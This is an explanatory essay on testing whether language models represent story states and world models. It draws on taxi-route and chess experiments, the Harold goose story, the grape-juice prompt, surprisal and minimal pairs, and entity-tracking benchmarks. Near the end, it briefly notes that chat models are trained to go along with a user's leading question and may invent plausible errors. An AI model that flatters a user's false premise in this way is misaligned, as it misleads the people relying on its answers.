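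Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, and the networks predicted a valid next turn nearly 100% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the predictions implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The networks also became much worse at finding a route when the taxi was forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the real map.

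That conclusion was probably wrong for one of these networks. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the network that had learned from random walks through the city. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from these activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they changed the network's internal position to a different intersection, its next turn was usually correct for the new location. The network's internal map was good, but its position on that map was sometimes wrong, especially on journeys much longer than those in its training data. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for its true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

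The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same measures. In one, 12.7% of intersections passed the 90% test, and in the other, 17.1% did. So a network can predict valid turns whether its map is faithful or poor, and we couldn't have told which from its predictions on ordinary journeys. Beckmann and colleagues think the training data made the biggest difference. That seems reasonable, since random walks visit side streets in every direction and shortest routes rarely do.

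*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in physics. A network accurately predicted the paths of planets, but when it was used to predict the forces on them, the results followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's law of gravity. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that this line of work used up to 20 billion tokens of training data, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the gap. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits decades before Newton explained them, and a network can likewise predict where a planet will go next from the shape of its path.

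### What makes a continuation diagnostic

A continuation is good evidence when a model that didn't represent the implication would hardly ever write it. For example, the story in which the world ends might close with a line about the silence and the absence of anyone to remember Harold. A model that tracks who is alive might write such an ending only 60% of the time, since it could also stop earlier or close with a moral for the reader. A model that doesn't track this might write it 2% of the time. These numbers are invented too, but the ratio is now 30, which raises the probability that the model tracks who is alive from 50% to 97%. This ending is much stronger evidence than the one about the faithful flock, even though the tracking model writes it less often (60% against 95%), because the other model almost never produces it.

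To keep that second percentage low, the story has to be new, so that the model can't have read the ending or a discussion of it. The story's implication should also conflict with how such stories usually end. For example, a goose might save his flock by feeding them berries that erase every memory of him, and then fly away. Such a story usually ends with the flock telling their goslings about him. If the model instead writes that a gosling finds an old nest and nobody can tell her whose it was, it has probably taken into account what the berries did.

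We should still check how unusual that ending is, because some stories do have forgotten heroes. A rough check is to have the model finish the story 100 times with the sentence about the berries and 100 times without it. If the flock forgets him in 60 endings with the sentence and 30 without it, the likelihood ratio is about 2, which raises a 50% probability only to 67%.

Sutskever's example needs the same care. The mystery should be unpublished, the clues should settle who did it, and the culprit shouldn't be the person an experienced mystery reader would guess without the clues. Asking a language model to write the mystery may not work, because Wagner and colleagues found that models' detective stories were often misleading but generally lacked clues that led to a coherent solution.

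Harold's story no longer qualifies as a test of understanding, because it has been online since 2023 along with a long discussion of what is wrong with its last paragraph. If a model gave it a suitably empty ending today, it might have learned to do so from that discussion.

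## What a bad continuation shows

Marcello's argument about Harold runs in the opposite direction to Sutskever's. He argues that a model that represented the end of the world would not have written survivors into the last paragraph, and that ChatGPT did write them in, so it did not represent the end of the world. The conclusion follows if both premises are true. People disagree about whether Harold's last line is a contradiction at all, but the bigger problem is that the first premise assumes a model never contradicts what it represents. This assumption about how models produce text can fail in several ways.

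### The grape juice story

In August 2020, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis of New York University used the same argument against GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had announced in May. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. The first prompt in their MIT Technology Review article, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, is a story in which you pour yourself some cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, you have a cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead."

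Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 had "only the dimmest sense of what those words mean". They thought that it wrote the ending because phrases like "You are now dead" often follow phrases like "you can't smell anything" and "So you drink it", and that it did so without working out whether grape juice is safe.

Their full list of results supports this explanation quite well. In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis also tried the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At temperature 0, where the program always picks the most likely token, the drinker ended up in hospital every time, and they marked all three endings as successes. But a model that predicted disaster whatever was in the glass would have written the same endings, so these successes are as doubtful as the failure. At a more random setting, the drinker took two gulps of the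 bleach mixture and thought it tasted OK.

The list is much less useful as a measure of how often GPT-3 went wrong. Marcus and Davis first tried their prompts in AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled sensibly and kept no record of how many there were. They labeled 71 of the remaining 157 tests successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless", because if the game and GPT-3 had behaved identically, the list would have contained only failures. The writer Gwern pointed out in *GPT 3* that GPT-3 solved half of the prompts that the game had failed.

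Some of the labels are also debatable. In one story, you have no spoon for your soup and try to drink it with your eyeglasses. In GPT-3's continuation, you ask a neighbour to share his spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. One blogger objected that nobody drinks soup with their eyeglasses either, and that a story this strange should continue strangely.

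Marcus had published a similar list of mistakes by GPT-2, the previous model. Users who tried those examples on GPT-3 reported that it handled them well, although it still did not directly answer a question about where some clothes were after a trip to the dry cleaner's. So some failures that looked fundamental in GPT-2 were gone in GPT-3. The grape juice story is no longer a good test, because newer models may have been trained on text about it.

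### Can a failure show that knowledge is absent?

After a week of trying out GPT-3, largely on poems and parodies, Gwern concluded that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". If any prompt gets the right answer, the model has the knowledge, but a failure may be due to the prompt. Gwern compared this to giving a child an IQ test. A child can hardly do very well by accident but can easily do badly on purpose, so a low score means little if the child dislikes the psychologist. Similarly, about 4% of people in a survey may agree that lizard people rule the earth, and we don't conclude that people can't understand questions.

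Marcus and Davis had anticipated this defence. They reported that GPT-3 got the grape juice question right when the prompt explained that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and offered a choice between "a dangerous mixture" and "a safe mixture". They replied that you can't know in advance which wording will work.

That example is also a problem for Gwern's rule. A program that chose between the two options at random would be right half the time, so one right answer has a likelihood ratio of at most 2, which is far from proof.

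The other half of the rule can't be strictly true either. If representing a fact makes a good continuation more likely, it must also make a bad one less likely, so a bad continuation is some evidence that the model doesn't represent the fact. But it can be weaker evidence than a good continuation. On the invented figures used earlier, an ending about there being no one to remember Harold raises the probability that the model is tracking the survivors from 50% to 97%, while any other ending lowers it only to 29%. Gwern's rule fits cases like this.

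A wrong answer to an easy question can be stronger evidence than a right one, because a model that knows the answer will rarely miss it. Suppose a model picks the right option 95% of the time if it knows the answer and 50% of the time if it doesn't. If we start with a 50% chance that the model knows, a right answer raises that chance to about 66%, and a wrong one lowers it to about 9%.

### How a model can contradict what it represents

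A base model predicts what an author would write, including mistakes. If one in ten writers of such fables forgets that everyone is dead, a perfect predictor will write survivors into one ending in ten, however well it keeps track of who is dead. Gwern warned that typos in a prompt can have a similar effect, because careless text usually continues carelessly. The first version of the grape juice prompt was missing a word, but the drinker still died after Marcus and Davis corrected it, so the typo probably wasn't the cause.

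Random sampling is another source of contradictions. Gordon, who worked at a company that uses language models to write fiction, gave GPT-3 a story about a friend called Sally who has no arms. The narrator runs through a park, where John, Sarah and Billy each wave hello, and GPT-3 wrote that Sally waved too. It had given "waved" a 35% probability, so on most attempts it would have written something else. After this sentence, GPT-3 gave a high probability to a remark that it was sweet of Sally to wave "even though she doesn't have any arms". It may have just copied the phrase from earlier in the text, but Sally's lack of arms was clearly still affecting its predictions.

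Gordon suspects that both a picture of the scene and simpler habits contribute to each word the model writes. One such habit is continuing a pattern, and three friends in a row had just waved. Sampling adds another difficulty, because some unlikely words bring something new into a story and others contradict it. A setting that makes stories livelier will therefore also tend to make them less consistent.

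The temperature was 0, so "You are now dead" can't be the result of unlucky sampling. But the most likely next token doesn't have to belong to the most likely outcome. Harmless endings could begin in many different ways, each with a small probability, while nearly all the fatal endings begin with "You". The program would then write that the drinker dies even if it gave survival the higher probability overall.

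Genre is a better explanation for the grape juice story. A narrator who mentions an absentminded mistake, a drink that looks fine and a blocked nose is usually leading up to something bad. Gwern made the general point that readers assume the details in a text are relevant, so irrelevant details in a prompt change what should come next. In the corrected version, GPT-3 went on to give the kind of moral that ends a cautionary tale, which was to make sure you know what you are drinking. Genre isn't a complete excuse, though, because a good author who knew that grape juice was harmless would have found some other way for the drink to go wrong.

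Finally, the model may be able to work out a fact but not have done so while writing. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and Gwern noted that GPT-3 could often solve a problem by writing out the steps when it couldn't solve it all at once. To avoid writing "those who heard his story", ChatGPT would have had to infer that the end of the world left no one to hear it. It made this inference when a commenter asked about the error, but perhaps not while it was writing. In that case Marcello was partly right, because ChatGPT didn't represent the fact when it wrote the phrase.

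### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they do with it on a particular occasion. Someone who loses track of a long sentence when tired still knows the grammar. Similarly, a model might represent which characters are alive and still write a bad ending.

If we can blame every mistake on the prompt or the sampling, no result would count against the claim that the model represents the story. We should therefore test each explanation by what it predicts. If sampling caused the slip, it should be uncommon across many attempts. If the genre caused it, it should go away when the same events appear in a news report. If the model failed to work out the fact in time, asking it to list the survivors before it writes should help. The remedy should also work on new stories, not just the one it was found on.

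Gwern had suggested that a prompt could tell GPT-3 not to answer nonsense questions. Davis tried a similar prompt, which allowed GPT-3 to answer "Yo be real" to nonsense and "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer. GPT-3 answered "Yo be real" to three meaningful questions and "I don't know" to at least five easy ones. When Davis reran some of the questions without the "I don't know" option, GPT-3 got them wrong, so the option hadn't been hiding correct answers. The prompt helped with one problem, but it didn't bring out a reliable ability to tell sense from nonsense.

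Some critics would say that none of this matters, because a system that makes mistakes unless someone helps it lacks something important, whatever its activations contain. The person who rewords the prompt until the answer comes out right already knows the answer. Someone who needed to know whether the drink was safe couldn't tell whether to trust the wording that produced "safe" or the one that produced "dead". A commenter on *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* wouldn't credit a person with grasping an idea they kept getting wrong "unless handheld", and saw no reason to apply a lower standard to ChatGPT.

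This is a good argument about reliability. To decide whether to trust a model to write a consistent story, you need its error rate, and any knowledge it fails to use matters little. But the argument doesn't show whether the model represents the story, which affects how to fix the errors. As Gordon pointed out, if a model has the right answer and a habit overrides it, suppressing the habit might be enough. If the model never learned to keep track of the story because the habit was right so often in training, it would have no other way to get the answer once the habit was suppressed.

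The argument also depends on the model getting it wrong consistently, and one story about a goose can't show that.

### Illegal chess moves

Marcello's other evidence was the chess game in which ChatGPT made an illegal move. Chess is a cleaner test than a story because its rules settle which moves are legal, while a strange continuation of a story may suit the genre. A commenter on the post was willing to bet that even a heavily fine-tuned GPT-3 couldn't play a chess game of any real length without breaking the rules.

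That was in February 2023. In September, Slatton (2023) reported that a new OpenAI model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at a rating of around 1800, which is good club level. Slatton had previously found that GPT-4 couldn't play properly even with a description of the board. The difference seemed to be that GPT-4 was a chat model, while the new model completed text and could continue a bare list of moves. The programmer Adam Karvonen ran a larger evaluation, in which the new model played 150 games against the chess program Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. By one count, 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal, and a commenter under Marcello's post cited a higher figure.

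*Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) reports a result that looks much worse. The same model produced an illegal output in 70 of 439 games against Stockfish, or 16%. But 53 of these outputs were all or the start of "1-0", which in a game record means that White has won. The model was nearly always playing Black in these games and was usually losing badly, so it had in effect resigned. The heading of Acher's standard prompt also gave the result as 1-0. Six more outputs stopped just before naming the piece a pawn would become, and five began a comment. That leaves six of the 439 games with an ordinary illegal move.

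So the commenter's prediction was wrong about this family of models, though it may have been right about the models of the time. Acher also tested text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and 72 of its 73 games contained illegal moves. But *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argues that ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1000 if prompted correctly. The format of the prompt matters for chat models. Willison (2024) describes experiments by the blogger Dynomight in which giving the model three examples of valid moves greatly improved its play, and having it repeat the whole game before each move also helped. Repeating the game would help if the model could work out the position but hadn't always done so in time.

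A network can represent a chessboard almost perfectly and still occasionally make an illegal move. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained small networks only on millions of game records, and the best made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In another version, a probe correctly identified 99.2% of the squares from the network's activations, yet 0.3% of its moves were illegal. Karvonen didn't investigate whether the network's representation of the board was wrong when it made those moves.

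We can use these figures to estimate how strong Marcello's game was as evidence. ChatGPT wrote 26 moves, counting both sides, up to and including the illegal one. A player that made illegal moves 0.2% of the time would make one that early in about 5% of games. Text-davinci-003 had usually made one by then, so we can assume 50% for comparison. The likelihood ratio is about 0.1, so someone who started at even odds would now think there was about a 9% chance that ChatGPT was tracking the board. This is much stronger evidence than Harold's last paragraph, because a player who knows the position almost never makes an illegal move, while a storyteller who knows that everyone is dead might still write a comforting cliché. Marcello's mistake was to generalize from one model and one prompt to large language models as a whole.

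Language models still make illegal chess moves. In *GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as Other LLMs in Chess*, Acher used a sequence of four moves to lead both versions of GPT-5 into an illegal move. Acher called this "a very specific example", and it shows that such positions exist, but not how common they are.

### One slip or twenty stories

The same calculation applies to Harold's story, but nobody has measured the rates, so these numbers are invented. Suppose a model that tracks the survivors writes a bad ending 20% of the time, and one that doesn't writes a bad ending 60% of the time. A single bad ending then has a likelihood ratio of 20/60, or one third. For someone who started at even odds, it lowers the probability that the model tracks the survivors to 25%.

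Now suppose that we ask for the story 20 times and get 4 bad endings and 16 good ones. Each bad ending multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.6, and each good one multiplies them by 0.8/0.4:

(0.2 / 0.6)⁴ × (0.8 / 0.4)¹⁶ = 1/81 × 65,536 ≈ 809

The odds are now about 800 to 1 in favour of the model that tracks the survivors, even though it contradicted itself four times. If a critic published the 4 bad endings and left out the 16 good ones, a reader who didn't know about the omission would calculate odds of 81 to 1 against it. Enthusiasts can mislead in the same way by publishing only the good results. Gwern estimated that GPT-3 produced about one poem worth showing in every three to five attempts, so a page of its best poems is poor evidence of how good a typical attempt is.

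The result depends heavily on the assumed rates. Many models might end the story at the darkness, or with a moral, without tracking who was alive. If a model that doesn't track the survivors writes a bad ending only 25% of the time, the same 20 stories give a ratio of about 1.15, which is almost no evidence either way. To measure the actual rate, we would need a model we already knew didn't track the survivors, or at least a version of the story in which somebody survives, to see how often the model mentions mourners by default.

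The calculation also assumes that the 20 endings are independent, given which kind of model wrote them. They all continue the same prompt, so one odd phrase in it could affect every ending. If they provided only as much evidence as 5 independent endings, 1 bad and 4 good, the odds would be about 5 to 1 instead of 800 to 1. At temperature 0 there is only one observation, however many times we repeat it. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* noted that a model can give the same wrong answer every time at this setting, even when sampling several answers and ranking them would almost always produce the right one. A better test would use 20 different stories about the end of the world instead of 20 endings to Harold's story.

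### Contradictions in long stories

Researchers have recently started counting contradictions on a large scale. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had models write stories from 2,000 prompts, each asking for 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, then looked for pairs of contradictory passages and had to quote both.

| Model | Contradictions per 10,000 words | Contradictions per story | Average length in words |
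|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.11 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.16 | 5,584 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 0.15 | 3,724 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.45 | 0.38 | 1,442 |

The checker found about one contradiction for every eleven stories by GPT-5, each about as long as two or three chapters of a novel. Stronger models have come out since. Most of the errors concerned factual details or the order of events, and longer stories had more errors, roughly in proportion to their length. The contradicted fact typically appeared in the first third of the story, and the contradiction around the middle. For errors about geography, the average gap between the fact and the contradiction was 31% of the story's length.

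The true rates are probably higher, because the checker found only 55% of the 1,000 errors that the researchers planted in 200 stories. Two professional web novelists found 17%. If professional writers miss this many contradictions when looking for them, a fair number presumably survive in the published fiction that models learn from. The checker also can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate surprise, so it would count Harold's ending as an error even if the fable reading is correct.

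In two smaller models, the passages with contradictions had 12% and 19% higher entropy than the text as a whole, which means that probability was spread more evenly over the possible next words. The researchers conclude that a model "does not err unknowingly", which is too strong a claim for this evidence. Any sentence that introduces a name, a date or a place is likely to be harder to predict than average, whether or not it contradicts anything, so the right comparison would be with correct sentences of the same kind. The result does fit the idea that some contradictions occur when a model happens to pick the wrong word from several plausible ones.

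Keeping notes on a story can help a model avoid contradictions. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models write one scene at a time. Their program records the current state of the story, sets out what must be true before and after the next scene, checks the draft against this, and has the model rewrite any sentences that conflict. They tested it on 20 prompts from *Lost in Stories*. At a target length of 3,000 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 1.07 contradictions per 10,000 words when it wrote normally and 0.13 with the program, or about ten errors in 20 stories compared with one. GPT-5.4-nano had no contradictions with or without the program.

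With so few stories, some of the improvements mean very little. The reported 79% drop for Qwen3.5-Plus appears to come from one error in each set of 20 stories, with the second error in a much longer story. The DeepSeek result is harder to dismiss. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so most of its contradictions must have been about facts it could keep straight. It could use those facts when the program supplied them, but often failed to when it had to find them in its own earlier text.

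## Comparing the probabilities of rival continuations

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token, so reading those probabilities is faster than estimating them by collecting 20 endings and counting the bad ones. A researcher who can see them can write an ending, feed it to the model token by token, and read off the probability the model assigns to it. Because the model doesn't have to generate the ending, random sampling doesn't affect the result. The researcher can then change a fact in the story and measure again to test the model's sensitivity to the change.

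### Surprisal

Researchers usually convert the probability of a piece of text into its surprisal, which is high when the model finds the text unexpected. Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, use this formula for a single token:

s(tᵢ) = −log₂ P(tᵢ | t₀ … tᵢ₋₁)

P is the probability of the token given all the text before it, and surprisal is measured in bits. A token with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit.

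The surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, because the sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of .44 after "So long and thanks for", and "the" then has a probability of .77. Their surprisals are 1.18 and 0.38 bits, which add up to 1.56 bits. The two probabilities multiply to .34, which also has a surprisal of 1.56 bits.

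A long sentence has a high total surprisal even if every word in it is ordinary. At 3 bits per word, the 14 words that end Harold's story would total 42 bits, a probability of about one in four trillion. A probability that low wouldn't mean the model had detected anything wrong, because there are trillions of ways to end a story, so we need something to compare it with.

### The goose pair

Suppose we write a second version of Harold's story, in which the darkness destroys only his pond. Three phrases change: the older geese talk about the end of the pond, the darkness will engulf the pond instead of the earth, and when it consumes Harold, "the pond came to an end". We also leave out Marcello's prompt, since it mentions the end of the world. The two stories are a minimal pair, meaning they differ in only one fact.

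We then give the model each version followed by the same closing sentence, the one about "those who heard his story". When only the pond is gone, geese elsewhere could have heard it. Say that the model gives the sentence a probability of 0.02 after the end of the world and 0.08 after the end of the pond. (The real probabilities would be far smaller, but only the ratio matters.)

- World destroyed: −log₂ 0.02 ≈ 5.64 bits
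- Pond destroyed: −log₂ 0.08 ≈ 3.64 bits
- Difference: log₂ (0.08 / 0.02) = 2 bits

The sentence is a cliché, which makes it more probable in both versions. If this makes it 16 times as probable, each surprisal falls by 4 bits and the difference stays at 2 bits. The effects of the sentence's length and wording cancel in the same way. A program that used only the typical endings of stories about heroes would give the sentence the same probability in both versions. The crude program that made "remembered" less probable after "came to an end" would also show no difference, because both versions contain those words.

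Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal argument for minimal pairs in the study of grammar. They write the probability of a sentence s as

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m)

where m is the message that someone wants to express, g is 1 if they express it grammatically and 0 if they make an error, and the sum runs over all combinations. An unusual message can outweigh good grammar. GPT-2, for example, found the correct sentence "The moons emerge" more surprising than the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. The probabilities tell us about grammar only if the two sentences express nearly the same message.

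Some linguists see the need for a comparison as a weakness of the models, because people can judge a sentence by itself. Marcello, for example, noticed Harold's impossible mourners without reading about a pond. But the model also reads only one story at a time. The researcher compares the results because a single probability mixes several influences.

The cliché may not raise the line's probability equally in both stories. A goose who dies for the whole world is a grander hero than one who dies for a pond, so a line about remembering him might fit the first story better, which would hide part of the difference. A bigger problem is that "those who heard his story" could be readers outside the fiction, as in a fable. The line would then suit both versions equally well, and even a model that fully understood them could give it the same probability in each. A better closing sentence would be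 "Geese on distant ponds told their goslings about him", since only survivors inside the story could do that.

It also helps to add a sentence whose probability should change in the opposite direction, such as "Nobody was left to tell his story." Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built a test of 4,374 items like this, each with two contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns either left or right. The model has to assign "The piano is right of Ali" a higher probability after the left turn, and "The piano is left of Ali" a higher probability after the right turn. It can't succeed just by favouring one of the sentences, because each is correct in only one context. All 20 open models they tested did worse than people overall, and spatial relations were among the hardest items.

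Researchers also have to choose which part of the sentence to measure. The problem in Harold's last line starts at "remembered". After "remembered by", the words "those who heard his story" may be about equally probable in both versions, in which case they add only noise to the total. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024) reports that models were correct about 95% of the time when researchers compared the probabilities of the critical words. Whole-sentence probabilities responded to context much less reliably.

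One pair isn't enough, however carefully we design it. A model that didn't track who was alive would still show a difference in the right direction about half the time because of quirks of wording.

### Where is the key?

Early results with this kind of comparison were poor. Beyer and colleagues shuffled the first four sentences of five-sentence stories and left the last in place. The smallest version of GPT-2 assigned the last sentence a lower probability after the shuffled story than after the original only 50% of the time, no better than chance. But some of the shuffled stories still made sense, so the low score was partly due to the test.

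In August 2026, Drożdż and Heilbron published a more careful test, and gave it to people as well as models. A program generated short stories about someone tidying a room, at five levels of complexity:

- Level 1: one object in one place
- Level 2: one object that moves between two places
- Level 3: two objects and three places
- Level 4: three objects and three places, with the moves interleaved
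- Level 5: four objects and four places (models only)

Each story came with a test in one of two formats. In the explicit format, people and models completed a prompt such as "The key is in the ..." in their own words. In the implicit format, people chose between two continuations, and the researchers checked which one the model assigned a higher probability. In one story, Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves the wallet to a box. In the right continuation, she later takes it from the box, and in the wrong one, she takes it from the bag.

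The 48 human readers had up to 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to respond. For each format, Drożdż and Heilbron excluded anyone who scored below 50%, which left 41 people for the explicit format and 43 for the implicit one. From level 1 to level 4, accuracy fell from 87.2% to 65.0% on explicit questions and from 89.0% to 76.0% on implicit ones. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference, so people seem to have struggled with the number of things to track rather than the length of the story.

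The models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters (weights).

| Reader | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75.3% | 79.3% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (base) | At or below chance | 53.5% |
| Pythia, 12 billion (base) | At or below chance | 89.6% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion (base) | Not the main test | 88.5% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion (chat) | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion, and Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | Near-perfect | Near-perfect |

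Guessing would score 50% in the implicit format, so the smallest Pythia model had barely learned the task. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters did as well as people. Larger models generally did better, but the base version of OLMo 2 did worse at 32 billion parameters than at 13 billion, perhaps because its developers changed how they trained it. The two largest models were nearly perfect even at level 5.

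Accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the original when the researchers used invented objects like the "kel", or unlikely ones such as a squid, a volcano or "justice". Yet the models assigned the nonsense stories probabilities 10¹⁷ to 10²⁷ times lower, or 56 to 90 extra bits of surprisal. The strange words made both continuations far less probable without changing which one was more probable, so comparing the two removed the words' effect, as it should in the goose pair.

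Further training as a chat model raised explicit accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points but did not raise implicit accuracy and sometimes lowered it. This suggests that the base models could already track the objects and the training mostly taught them to answer questions.

Success on the easier stories is weaker evidence of understanding, because a model may be able to reject the wrong continuation without following the story. In the level 1 example that Drożdż and Heilbron print, Dora puts a photo into a bag, and the wrong continuation has her take it out of a drawer that the story never mentioned. A model could reject this merely by assigning higher probability to words that have already appeared. At level 5 the story mentions all four places, so that shortcut no longer works, and the largest models still succeeded.

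The more serious problem is that the stories state the answer. In every example in the paper, the last sentence that moves the object also names its final place, so a model only has to find that sentence. Nonsense words don't make this any harder. Harold's story, by contrast, requires an inference. Drożdż and Heilbron don't claim that their results show human-level understanding of stories in general.

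The comparison with people also gives the models an advantage, because they have access to every word of the story, whereas the human readers seem to have answered from memory.

### Why an earlier test found so much less

Three years earlier, a similar experiment had suggested that models needed to be hundreds of times larger. In *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, Kim and Schuster (2023) gave models a description of seven numbered boxes, each holding up to three objects, followed by as many as 12 changes, such as "Remove the car from Box 1" or "Move the car from Box 1 to Box 3". After two worked examples, the model had to list what was in the boxes. An answer counted as correct only if it named every object in a box and nothing else.

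GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, mostly repeated the boxes' original contents. GPT-3.5, whose training had included a lot of computer code, still correctly gave the contents of more than 25% of boxes after seven changes to them. Kim and Schuster suggested that models learn to keep track of things from code because a program works only if its variables have the right values.

*Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) reports that extra training on code clearly helped two open models, the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, keep track of what was in a set of boxes. The paper also shows how misleading an average score can be on this task. An earlier model, Llama 7B, was right about 98% of the boxes that nothing had happened to and 4% of the boxes that had changed. It could get the unchanged boxes right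 by copying the opening description.

A model with 175 billion parameters failed the test with the boxes, while one with 410 million matched people on the tidying stories. Drożdż and Heilbron think much of the difference comes from task demands, which are difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from research on children, who may fail a test because they don't understand the question. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) illustrates it with sums, where larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, but turning the sum into a word problem adds a demand for reading.

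Hu and Frank tested 13 open base models and found that they generally did better when they had to choose between answers than when they had to produce one. This gap was usually larger in smaller models. (Pythia was an exception, with a gap that stayed about the same size as the models grew.)

Asking a model what it predicts also tests whether it understands the question and can report its prediction. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares asking with measuring probabilities directly. For the phrase "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word, or can quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. Direct measurement nearly always did at least as well as asking.

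Task demands probably don't explain the whole difference, because the box task also requires more tracking. It has seven boxes and up to 12 changes, and Kim and Schuster said that most people couldn't do it from memory. The question is also harder, because we can tell where an object is from its last move alone, but to know what is in a box we need its original contents and everything that has gone in or out since. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models tend to gather the relevant facts when they reach the question instead of tracking the boxes' contents as they read.

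Someone could separate these explanations by giving small models the box task as a choice between two continuations. If the models still failed, the difficulty would be in tracking rather than in writing out the answer. The role of code also remains unclear, because the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included code.

### When probabilities mislead

Comparisons between different sentences are harder to interpret than the goose pair. Suppose one ending has 4 tokens and a total surprisal of 12 bits, and another has 10 tokens and 20 bits. The shorter ending is more probable as a whole, but the longer one is less surprising per token (2 bits versus 3). Beyer and colleagues used the average per token because their sentences differed in length, while Drożdż and Heilbron used the total. Each measure is reasonable for some purposes, but a result that depends on the choice between them is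 weak evidence.

A continuation's probability also depends on its wording. There are thousands of ways to describe mourning for Harold, such as "his flock wept" or "the geese grieved for days", just as there are for the harmless endings to the grape juice story. Any one of them can have a low probability even if mourning is likely overall. Using the same sentence in both versions of the story removes much of this problem, but it doesn't show the total probability the model gives to mourning.

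Many researchers can't make these measurements on the strongest models. Hu and Levy reported that OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens in one of its models. Without probabilities, a researcher can still generate many endings to each version and count those with mourners. But distinguishing a rate of 2% from one of 8% with reasonable confidence takes about 200 endings per version.

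Further training also shifts a chat model's probabilities, as the drop in OLMo 2's implicit accuracy suggests. It is therefore better to run the goose pair on the base model too, if one is available.

Finally, a model can give a continuation a low probability without treating it as a contradiction. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) found that models could give a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence ending in "explorer". An explorer is unlikely to give out parking tickets, but a brake can't do it at all. The models probably made this error because brakes are more closely related to cars.

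The 2 bits in the goose pair are ambiguous in the same way. In a hypothetical third version, the world survives but Harold leaves at night and tells nobody where he is going. His story could still spread but is unlikely to, so the closing sentence might also become 2 bits more surprising. A reader couldn't tell from the number alone whether the model treated Harold's admirers as impossible or only as improbable.

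## Asking the model what happened

A researcher can test whether a model has understood that Harold's world is empty by asking it, "Is anyone left alive?" This works on any chat model, even if the developer keeps the model's probabilities private, and it doesn't depend on the model mentioning survivors in its ending. But a question can reveal part of its answer.

The commenter who told ChatGPT that there was an error in the last paragraph of Harold's story gave it a big hint, because that paragraph has only two sentences and little else to criticise. Another commenter added that the errors ChatGPT invents tend to be plausible, so when a story has a real error, the invented one will often match it. This second commenter conceded that a match wouldn't be pure luck, because ChatGPT would still need to rate the real error as more plausible than the alternatives.

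Some questions give away less. "Does this story contain an error?" doesn't locate the error but still suggests there is one. "Who is alive at the end?" doesn't mention errors, but it directs the model's attention to survivors. A question can also mislead. "What did the other geese do the next morning?" assumes that there were other geese and a next morning. If the model replies that there weren't, this is strong evidence that it has followed the story, because the easy answer was wrong. If it describes what the geese did, this is weaker evidence that it hasn't followed the story, because developers train chat models to go along with what a user asks.

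The commenter could also have made the same claim about the version in which only the pond is destroyed, where the last paragraph contains no error. If ChatGPT still objected that nobody was left to remember him, we could infer very little from its answer about the original story.

### Hits and false alarms

One pair of stories isn't enough to measure this, so a researcher collects many flawed stories and an equal number of sound ones, and asks the model the same question about each. Reporting an error in a flawed story counts as a hit, and reporting one in a sound story counts as a false alarm.

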